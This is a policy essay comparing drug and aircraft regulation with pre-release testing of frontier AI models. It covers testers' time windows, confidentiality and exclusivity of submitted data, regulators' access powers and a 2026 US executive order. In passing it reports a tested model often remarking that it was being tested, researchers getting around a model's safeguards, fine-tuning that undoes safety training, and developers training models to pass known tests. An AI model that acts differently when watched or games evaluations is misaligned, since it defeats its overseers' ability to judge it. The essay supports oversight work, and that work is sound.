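Drug companies pay for most of this work. In fiscal 2027 they pay $4,600,753 for an application that includes clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The agency sets the rates so that applications bring in 20% of the revenue and annual fees 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A company pays the application fee when it applies and does not get it back if the FDA turns the drug down. An approved drug then brings in the annual fee, but one product adds little to the programme's revenue. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the expected base revenue for 2027 at about $1.5 billion.

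In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $1.76 billion on the programme, 77% of it from fees. Fees paid for about 1,224 full-time positions on this work in its Office of New Drugs, and the general budget paid for 88. Reviewing an application for a new active ingredient or a new biological product took 7,849 staff hours on average. At the agency's standard of 2,080 hours a year, that is nearly four people working full time for a year.

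Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027. The FDA discusses its goals with the industry before each renewal, so the companies under review have some influence over how much time their reviewers get, though they do not choose the reviewers.

The FDA has had a staff shortage despite the fees it collects. It lost many people to layoffs and early retirement in 2025, and it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In fiscal 2025 it made only 24 of the hires it had promised under the fee agreement, down from 100 the year before.

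The FDA has mostly met its deadlines for decisions. For applications and other submissions from fiscal 2024, it met all 10 of its review goals, but only 25 of its 32 goals for meetings, replies and other procedures. Preliminary figures for 2025 show it meeting 8 of 10 review goals. Officials may be giving decision deadlines priority over communication with companies, although the figures alone cannot show the reason for the difference.

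### The one- to two-month reviews

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which was meant to cut review time from 10–12 months to one or two months. A drug could qualify by addressing one of five national priorities, including affordability, a public health crisis and moving production to the United States. The company could send its application in parts and had more contact with FDA staff. A panel from several disciplines then discussed the review team's recommendation with senior leaders. The legal standard for approval did not change.

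By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the programme and awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. The health department says the pilot continues.

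These approvals show that the FDA can finish some reviews in a fraction of the normal time. They are weak evidence that a short review is as good as a long one, because the sample is only twelve drugs, patients have not taken them for long, and the agency chose which drugs to include. At least one was a higher dose of Wegovy, a weight-loss drug the agency already knew well. The programme also drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that had met demands from President Trump, such as lower prices.

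Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry meeting. If the same reviewers could do the same work in two months, it would be hard to explain why they normally take ten. Part of the explanation is probably priority, since a team that sets aside its other work for one drug delays the rest.

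### Clocks in Europe and in aviation

The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to evaluate a new medicine, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company to answer questions. It normally stops the clock at day 120, when it sends the company a list of questions, and can stop it again around day 180 if any remain. A slow answer therefore delays the decision without reducing the agency's review time. With these pauses, the evaluation usually takes about a year. The FDA's clock keeps running while the company answers questions, unless the answer amounts to a major amendment.

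Aviation regulators have no fixed deadline for deciding. An application to certify an airliner in the United States is valid for five years, or longer if the manufacturer shows at the start that it needs more time. If the project overruns, the manufacturer has to apply again or ask for an extension, and either way it may have to meet newer versions of the rules. The time limit therefore puts pressure on the manufacturer rather than the FAA. Boeing's 777X still had no certificate more than five years after its first flight.

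### Whether deadlines lead to worse decisions

The FDA's goals clearly affect when it decides. The approval lists in its report show that in fiscal 2025 it approved 11 new products under standard review 12.0 months after the application arrived and 11 under priority review after 8.0 months, which was the latest it could act and still meet its goal in each case.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter (also a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before their goal date with drugs approved at other times. In the original version of the paper, the drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the estimates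 were very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the paper's data contained errors, and that they found no significant difference after correcting them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data but maintained that the association persisted. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might shorten the discussion at the end of a review.

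Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longest over the drugs with the most doubtful safety. Approvals near the deadline would then turn out worse even if nobody had hurried. The studies make it plausible that deadlines do some harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

An FDA reviewer who still has doubts on the last day of a review can recommend a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its current form, while an AI tester can only withhold an opinion.

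### How long AI testers get

Developers do not always disclose how long outside testers had with a model. The fullest list of known cases is in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model, spot-checked it, and quoted the developers' system cards and the testers' reports. The table's cases come from this list, except for GPT-6 Astra, whose figure comes from OpenAI's system card.

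| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
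| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The known cases may not be typical, and the periods are not strictly comparable, because some are days of testing and others are the time between first access and release. Still, nothing in them suggests that testers have been given more time as models have become more capable.

METR's test of GPT-5 is the longest clearly documented recent case. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the day before release, it had 20 business days, although its report describes three weeks of work.

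Testers who have little time may be unable to give a formal assessment, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's first tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and it decided against a formal assessment because these would have taken a long time to develop.

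Charnock and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms. In one to three weeks, testers can run public benchmarks and their existing attacks, which often reveal only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, build software to help the model perform at its best, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A short test can still provide good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

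The EU Code of Practice states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of testing. Charnock and colleagues read this as a requirement for companies that sign the code, though "most" allows exceptions, which the code does not list. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside AI tests, similarly says 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. Nearly all the periods in the table are much shorter. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 provides for a 30-day window of voluntary government access before release.

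The European figure is a minimum that protects the testers, whereas the FDA's goals limit review time for the company's benefit. The FDA needs no minimum because the company cannot sell its drug until officials have finished. Copying the FDA's deadlines without its power to withhold approval would therefore limit AI testers' time without guaranteeing them any.

### What a minimum period would cost

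The main objection is delay. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster. He argued that drugs and aircraft can take years to approve, while AI companies release new models every two months, and he expected new models to get "stuck in a long queue", according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026).

For drugs, most of those years go into the trials. The FDA's own review takes 8 to 12 months, but even that would be far too long for a product that its maker replaces every two months. If a developer releases a model every 61 days, the possible review periods compare as follows:

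| Review period | Calendar days | Share of the interval between releases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | 3 | 5% |
| 20 business days | 28 | 46% |
| 30 days | 30 | 49% |
| 1 year | 365 | 598% |

With a one-year review, the developer would have about six models waiting at any time, and each would be six generations old when customers got it. The 20-day and 30-day periods take up nearly half of the two months between releases, but the developer could still release a model every two months because it can train the next one while testers examine the current one. Each model would come out up to four weeks later than it otherwise would.

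A 28-day review period would often delay release by less than 28 days, because developers already spend some time testing a nearly finished model. Apollo received its first Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before release, so a 28-day period starting then would have added 16 days. METR's access to GPT-5 began 28 days before release, so the same rule would have added no delay.

Sacks's queue is a separate problem that depends on staffing. The average number of models under review equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the days each review takes. Suppose five developers each release a model every 61 days and each review takes 28 days. The regulator would then have an average of 5/61 × 28, or about 2.3, models under review at once. It could keep up if it had enough staff to review about three at a time, plus some reserve for busy months. With fewer staff, the queue would grow, whatever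 review period the law set.

The FDA's workload of 7,849 staff hours gives a rough idea of how many people an AI regulator would need. Doing that much work on one model in 20 eight-hour business days would take 49 people, and doing it in three days would take 327. An AI review might take fewer hours because computers can run thousands of tests at once, or it might take more because the methods are less settled. At the FDA's average cost of $236,465 per full-time position, 50 people would cost about $12 million a year, though AI specialists would probably be more expensive. Fees could cover that without making testers depend on a company's goodwill, provided that the law set the fee and developers had to pay it whatever the result.

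### Ways to shorten the wait

Testers could begin with earlier checkpoints, much as drug and aircraft officials start work long before the final evidence arrives. *Certified Safe* proposes that, before training begins, a developer submit a training timeline and estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow. Testers could compare those estimates with the checkpoints and use the final weeks to examine whatever surprised them.

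The weakness of this approach is that the model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues warn that even within 20 business days, a model may change so much that the results no longer apply to the released version. OpenAI's late changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards caused UK AISI a similar problem. A rule like the FDA's on major amendments could partly solve this. A small correction would not extend the review, while further training or a substantial change to the safeguards would add a fixed number of days. Developers would then have a reason to hand over a version close to the final one.

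Testers can also build simulated networks, write biology questions and agree on security arrangements months before they receive the model, so that they spend the review period testing. This preparation would help most with known dangers. It would have helped Apollo less with Opus 4.6, because the experiments Apollo wanted depended on how that model behaved.

The length of the review could also depend on how much the model differs from earlier ones. The FDA already spends less time on familiar products. An application for a drug whose active ingredient it has approved before takes 2,922 staff hours on average, 37% of the average for a drug with a new active ingredient. For AI, a minor update might need only a few days of repeated tests, and a model with much greater abilities might need 20 business days or more. But a developer would have a reason to call its model a minor update, and a modest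 change in training can produce an unexpected ability. So testers would have to run a short set of tests on every model first, and the regulator would need the power to extend the review if the results looked unusual.

A minimum review period seems easier to transfer to AI than most of what drug and aircraft regulators have, because no one has to define a safe AI model first. The 30-day wait before a drug trial is the closest precedent, since the company may go ahead unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI should count days only once testers have working access and the documents they need. Otherwise, developers could start the period with a model that testers cannot yet use properly. Europe's practice of stopping the clock would cover later interruptions.

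Without staff to carry out reviews, a rule of this kind would do little except delay releases, because the developer can release the model even if nobody has examined it by day 28. A period of about 20 business days, with shorter reviews for minor updates, seems compatible with a release every two months. Testers would have time to follow up a first surprising result, which they rarely have in three days, but they could not detect harms that appear only after months of use.

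## How submitted data are protected

A developer that gives reviewers its model and test records for four weeks takes the risk that they will reach a competitor. Drug and aircraft companies take a similar risk when they apply for approval. The law protects drug companies in two ways that people often confuse. Confidentiality rules stop the regulator from revealing a company's trade secrets. For a fixed number of years, data exclusivity also stops competitors from relying on the first company's tests to get their own products approved.

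Keeping test data confidential and barring competitors from relying on them are separate protections, and a company can have one without the other. A competitor can benefit from data it has never seen because the regulator has seen them. If the data are published, a competitor can read them but may still have no right to rely on them in an application.

### How a generic drug relies on the original trials

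An American company that wants to sell a copy of an approved drug does not have to repeat the trials. It must show that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers nearly the same amount of the drug to the blood at nearly the same rate. The company typically gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures their total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration. For each measure, it divides the average for the copy by the average for the original. The FDA generally requires the 90% confidence interval for each ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

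If the copy passes, the FDA relies on its earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective. The generic company never sees the original trial records. This works because the same molecule, at the same concentration in the blood, should have the same effects whoever made it.

Exclusivity delays this shortcut. The periods run from the original drug's approval:

| Product | Period | What competitors have to wait for |
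|---|---|---|
| US drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years | Applying (4 years if they challenge a patent) |
| US drug with a new use or other change that needed new clinical studies | 3 years | Approval of a copy with that change |
| US biologic (a medicine made from living cells or organisms) | 12 years | Approval of a close copy, though they can apply after 4 years |
| EU medicine, older rules | 8 years, then 2 more | Applying after 8 years and selling after 10, or 11 if the original gains an important new use |
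| EU medicine, reformed rules | 8 years, then 1 more | Applying after 8 years and selling after 9, or up to 11 if the original earns extensions |

EU negotiators agreed on the new protection periods in December 2025. A company can earn an extension if, for example, its medicine treats an unmet medical need. The new periods apply only after a transition, so the older ones still matter for medicines now on the market.

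Exclusivity is separate from patents, which can expire before or after exclusivity does. It also doesn't stop a competitor from running its own full set of trials.

The main international rule is Article 39.3 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It covers undisclosed test data that took considerable effort to produce and that a government requires before approving a drug or farm chemical containing a new chemical entity. The government must protect the data against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep them secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or it has taken steps to prevent such use.

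Article 39.3 sets no period of exclusivity, and governments disagree about whether it requires exclusivity at all. The United States and the EU have argued that it does. Many developing countries reply that a regulator who consults the original drug's file to approve a generic is not using it commercially. Under either reading, the article doesn't cover AI models.

### Whether exclusivity is worth its cost

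Critics object that exclusivity keeps prices high by blocking cheaper copies until it ends. In the United States, for example, several companies sold colchicine, an ancient gout remedy, without FDA approval for about 9 cents a pill. One company ran a trial, won approval in 2009 and received three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks. The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market, and the price rose to nearly $5.

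Defenders of exclusivity usually argue that it pays for trials nobody would otherwise run, and the colchicine case also supports this argument. The trial found that a low dose worked about as well as the customary high dose, with fewer side effects. Companies had little reason to run such a trial on an unpatented drug if competitors could use the result immediately. Patients benefited from the trial, but they probably paid far more for it than it cost to run.

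Critics also object that exclusivity leads to unnecessary trials. A competitor that doesn't want to wait for exclusivity to expire has to repeat the original trials, and some patients will get a placebo to answer a question the regulator has already settled.

The criticism that exclusivity keeps data secret is weaker, because publishing the data harms a company less where exclusivity applies. Competitors there still can't use the data to get approval. Companies resist publication partly because a competitor could submit the published reports in a country without exclusivity.

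A government can open safety data to the public and still limit how competitors use them, as American pesticide law does. Amendments passed in 1978 gave companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For 15 years after other data were submitted, a competitor could cite them only if it offered to pay the company that submitted them, with binding arbitration if the two could not agree on a price. The same amendments opened health, safety and environmental data to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. The U.S. Supreme Court described this system in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about whether the government was taking the companies' property.

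### When using test data takes property

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the EPA for its pesticides. It sued because the EPA could also consult the data when judging a competitor's product, and could disclose some of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices were a "taking", which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unless the government pays compensation.

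The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted the data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law did not say how the EPA could use or disclose the data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so there was no taking. A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, made unauthorised leaks by officials a crime, but the court did not regard this as a guarantee of secrecy.
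- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use. If the EPA broke that guarantee, it could be taking property.
- After that, the amended law set out in advance how the EPA could use and disclose the data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so there was no taking, provided that the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

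Even for the middle period, the court did not forbid the EPA to use the data. Monsanto first had to seek payment through arbitration, and could claim compensation from the government if that payment fell short. A legislature can therefore decide fairly freely what happens to data if it does so before companies submit them, but changing the terms afterwards may be expensive.

### The blueprints of the Fairchild F-45

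Aircraft manufacturers give the FAA drawings, engineering analyses and test reports that a competitor could use. The public can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. One request, for the plans of a 1930s aeroplane, led to a dispute that lasted 14 years.

Fairchild applied for a type certificate for its F-45 aircraft in 1935 and built fewer than 20 of them. In 1997 Greg Herrick, who owned one of the few survivors, asked the FAA for the certification records so that he could restore his plane. The agency contacted Fairchild's corporate successor, which objected. The FAA then refused the request, and Herrick sued and lost.

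Brent Taylor, a mechanic who restores antique aircraft, then asked for the same records. Lower courts held that Herrick's defeat bound Taylor too, because the two men were associates. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court set that ruling aside. The decision rested on each person's right to a day in court, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. It did not settle whether the blueprints were secret.

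The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia answered that question three years later, ruling for Taylor in *Taylor v. Babbitt* (2011). Fairchild had written to the government in 1955 allowing it to lend the records to people repairing their aircraft, without asking the borrowers to keep them confidential. The court held that this had ended the secrecy, and that Fairchild could not restore it by withdrawing permission more than 40 years later. It also found that 70-year-old technology for an obsolete aeroplane had no commercial value.

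The FAA had long protected the file with little reason beyond the company's objection. Agencies now have even more room to refuse requests for such files. They typically needed evidence that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm, until the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing* in 2019. According to Morgan Lewis, information now counts as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of secrecy. Varadarajan (2021) argues that this will greatly expand what companies can keep from the public. Under the new test, the age of the F-45's technology might no longer have been enough to get the file released, though the 1955 letter would still have helped Taylor.

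### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

AI companies depend on trade secrecy more than most companies do. Copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and much progress comes from know-how that is hard to patent. For these reasons, Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more AI companies to bring claims like Monsanto's.

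Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and whether it contained personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models released since 2022, and has no exception for trade secrets. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague.

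In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that compliance reveals anything valuable.

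xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not published a decision, and the law remained in force, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a ruling may not settle the claim about property.

A win for xAI would threaten laws that require publication more directly than a regulator's private access, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once the public knows it but can keep that protection if an official reads it in confidence. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers most of xAI's argument weak but accepts that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the law's purposes.

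One such purpose is safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against help with biological and other weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed such data, according to the group's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, but a high-level public summary wouldn't show this either. An inspector who could search the data in confidence would learn much more, and the developer would give away less.

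### Testing a model without receiving a copy

For AI, the most valuable secret is usually the model itself. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it immediately with enough computing power, whereas a company that steals a drug application still needs a factory and its own approval. Courts also cannot recall copies of stolen weights.

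Testers can do most of their work without a copy of the model. With "structured access", they send requests through an interface to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the results. The interface can provide some grey-box and white-box access, such as to the model's internal activations for a given prompt, without releasing the weights. Testers can read confidential documents in a room on the developer's premises, as inspectors in other industries do. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that close automatically, logs of what each visitor opened, and non-disclosure agreements.

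A more ambitious method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data private even from the machine's operator. In principle, a tester could run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Some existing enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

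Even limited access, such as to log-probabilities, may let testers work out a model's size and parts of its design. People who test models for several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these dangers in an "access–risk matrix". They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker substantially, and "low" that it contributes little. This table gives part of the matrix, with a dash where it has no rating:

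| What the tester can use | Theft of the model | Learning enough to rebuild it | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| The model's internals, read-only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
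| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft for prompts and answers as medium because of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Their ratings, which they call indicative, are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. The matrix of ratings covers private testers of closed models, not government regulators. Google supported the project.

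The last row is encouraging for plans to make developers submit their test records, because an inspector can't use those records to steal the model. The main danger is that a leak would show attackers which weaknesses the developer had found, so the records need secure storage, but not the extreme protection that weights need.

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with controls. They recommend that developers keep weights in environments that prevent export, and that contracts require testers to destroy data afterwards and report security breaches. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a project make every other risk worse, so access should expire automatically.

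They recommend logging testers' sessions and reviewing their query patterns, which would help catch distillation but could weaken the tests. A developer that reads every query learns the test and could train its next model to pass it. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the detailed logs itself and showing the developer only suspicious activity.

### Confidentiality rules for AI reviewers

Confidentiality rules need little change to work for AI. The Trade Secrets Act covers federal employees, so it already applies to CAISI's staff. An official who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. Private testers such as METR are bound mainly by contract. If an AI regulator relied on private testers, Congress could extend the criminal penalty to them, as it did in 1978 for contractors who handle pesticide data.

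The more important change would be to who decides what is secret. Under the 1972 pesticide law, a company marked the data it considered confidential and could go to court if the EPA disagreed and proposed to release them. In AI testing, the developer often makes the final decision, as OpenAI did over non-public information in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. An AI regulator could copy the EPA's older procedure almost word for word, which would let developers protect real secrets but prevent them from using confidentiality to hide bad results.

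The law should set the terms of confidentiality from the start, given what happened in *Monsanto*. Musser suggests that legislators who make disclosure a condition of a licence should avoid promising secrecy, though some scholars think that forcing a company to give up its secrets for a licence would be unconstitutional. Refusing to promise any secrecy would also give developers a reason to write down as little as possible. It seems better to promise secrecy for weights, training methods and working attacks, and to state that the regulator may publish test results and its own conclusions.

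### Whether any AI model is like a generic drug

Exclusivity is useful only where a later applicant could win approval by citing the first applicant's tests. This doesn't apply to two rival frontier models, even if they have the same abilities, because they were trained separately and tests of one are weak evidence of how the other behaves. A distilled model may seem closer to a generic drug, since it imitates the original's answers, but it has different weights and could match the original on thousands of ordinary prompts while lacking its safeguards on a few dangerous ones. Regulators can compare a generic with the original drug by measuring blood concentrations, but no equivalent measurement exists for AI models.

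A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so some of the original's tests could carry over. If testers had already fine-tuned the original to be as dangerous as they could make it and found it unable to help with a biological weapon, that would be good evidence that a version later adapted for legal work could not help either. Tests of the safeguards would not carry over, so the company that fine-tuned the model would have to repeat them. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2.

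The closest AI equivalent of a generic drug is an exact copy of a model. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and a second company offers the same model as an online service. The second company could use a checksum to prove that the weights are identical, which is stronger evidence of sameness than a generic drug company can give for its pills. It could then cite the original tests of the weights and would need to test only its own filters, instructions and tools.

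Even here, exclusivity would do little good. Developers that publish their weights usually want others to use them and can set conditions in the licence, while those that keep their weights private can already refuse to let anyone copy or adapt the model. The exclusivity periods used for drugs are also far too long for AI. A developer releasing a model every 61 days would release about 30 during a five-year period.

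The economic argument for exclusivity is also weaker for AI. Exclusivity rewards drug companies for running trials, which are among the largest costs of a new medicine and produce results that competitors could otherwise use for free. An AI developer spends heavily on training, and a competitor gains little from the developer's safety tests unless it offers the same model. Exclusivity could also do harm if it let one company control a test result that others need to fix a shared weakness.

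If an AI approval system let companies cite each other's tests, the pesticide payment rule would be a better model. The company hosting a copy could use the original developer's tests immediately and pay the developer part of their cost, with an arbitrator setting the amount if the two disagreed. Nobody would have to repeat a test just because another company owned the result.

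## The power to demand access and to withhold approval

Confidentiality rules make companies more willing to share their records, but drug and aircraft regulators don't depend on that willingness, because a company that refuses them access cannot sell its product.

### Why applicants hand over what regulators ask for

The FDA's rules allow it to refuse a new drug application if the company did not give inspectors an adequate chance to see its facilities, controls and relevant records. The agency could refuse an application on this ground regardless of the drug's merits.

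The company also carries the burden of proof, so officials don't have to prove that a drug would hurt anyone before refusing it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to refuse an application that lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works, or that contains too little information to show whether it is safe.

The same logic applies before the first trial, when the agency can impose a clinical hold because it has too little information about the danger. A hold can stop all or part of the proposed work. The agency must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days, and once the company has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to reply. The company bears the expense of delaying the trial in the meantime.

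A complete response letter lists what is wrong with an application, and the company usually tries to fix it. The letter is not a final refusal. A company that thinks the FDA is mistaken can ask for a hearing, and if the agency then formally refuses approval, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court. The court accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so it is hard to win an appeal by disputing the science.

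In aviation too, the applicant carries the burden of proof, so the FAA doesn't need a fine or a court order to enforce its right to inspect and test. If a manufacturer refused to let FAA pilots fly its prototype, the agency could not make the findings it needs to issue a certificate.

Once a product is on sale, the regulator has to justify stopping it. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately only if there is an imminent hazard to public health, and must then offer the company an expedited hearing. The FAA can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency, but the holder can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board has five days to decide that and 60 days to decide the whole appeal.

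### Executive Order 14409

No federal law gives American officials powers like these over AI models, so in 2026 they began with agreements. In early May CAISI announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the government said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements let CAISI test models, but it has no authority to restrict them.

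Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order on reviewing models before release. Srivastava reported for Reuters that, under the plan the White House described to companies in May, they could share models with the government up to 90 days before launch. Industry representatives argued that the 90-day period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

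Under the White House order, agencies first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together.

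The 30-day period therefore comes before the release to partners, which may happen well before public release. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the process.

The order does not penalize companies for staying out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to possible gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under it.

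Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to require a licence, but the provision does not stop them from using another law, and section 5 expressly preserves their existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

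### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its new model Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

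The Atlantic Council traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders settle the matter.

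The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

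The department's authority was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export, and that a bill to extend export controls to remote access was still before Congress. It also reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

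On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Because the two sides negotiated in private, these terms gave other developers little guidance.

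Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government's earlier request was not an order, but OpenAI received it when Anthropic's models had been offline for up to two weeks.

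A July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described the government as taking over AI companies' role in choosing early users. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

### The unpublished framework

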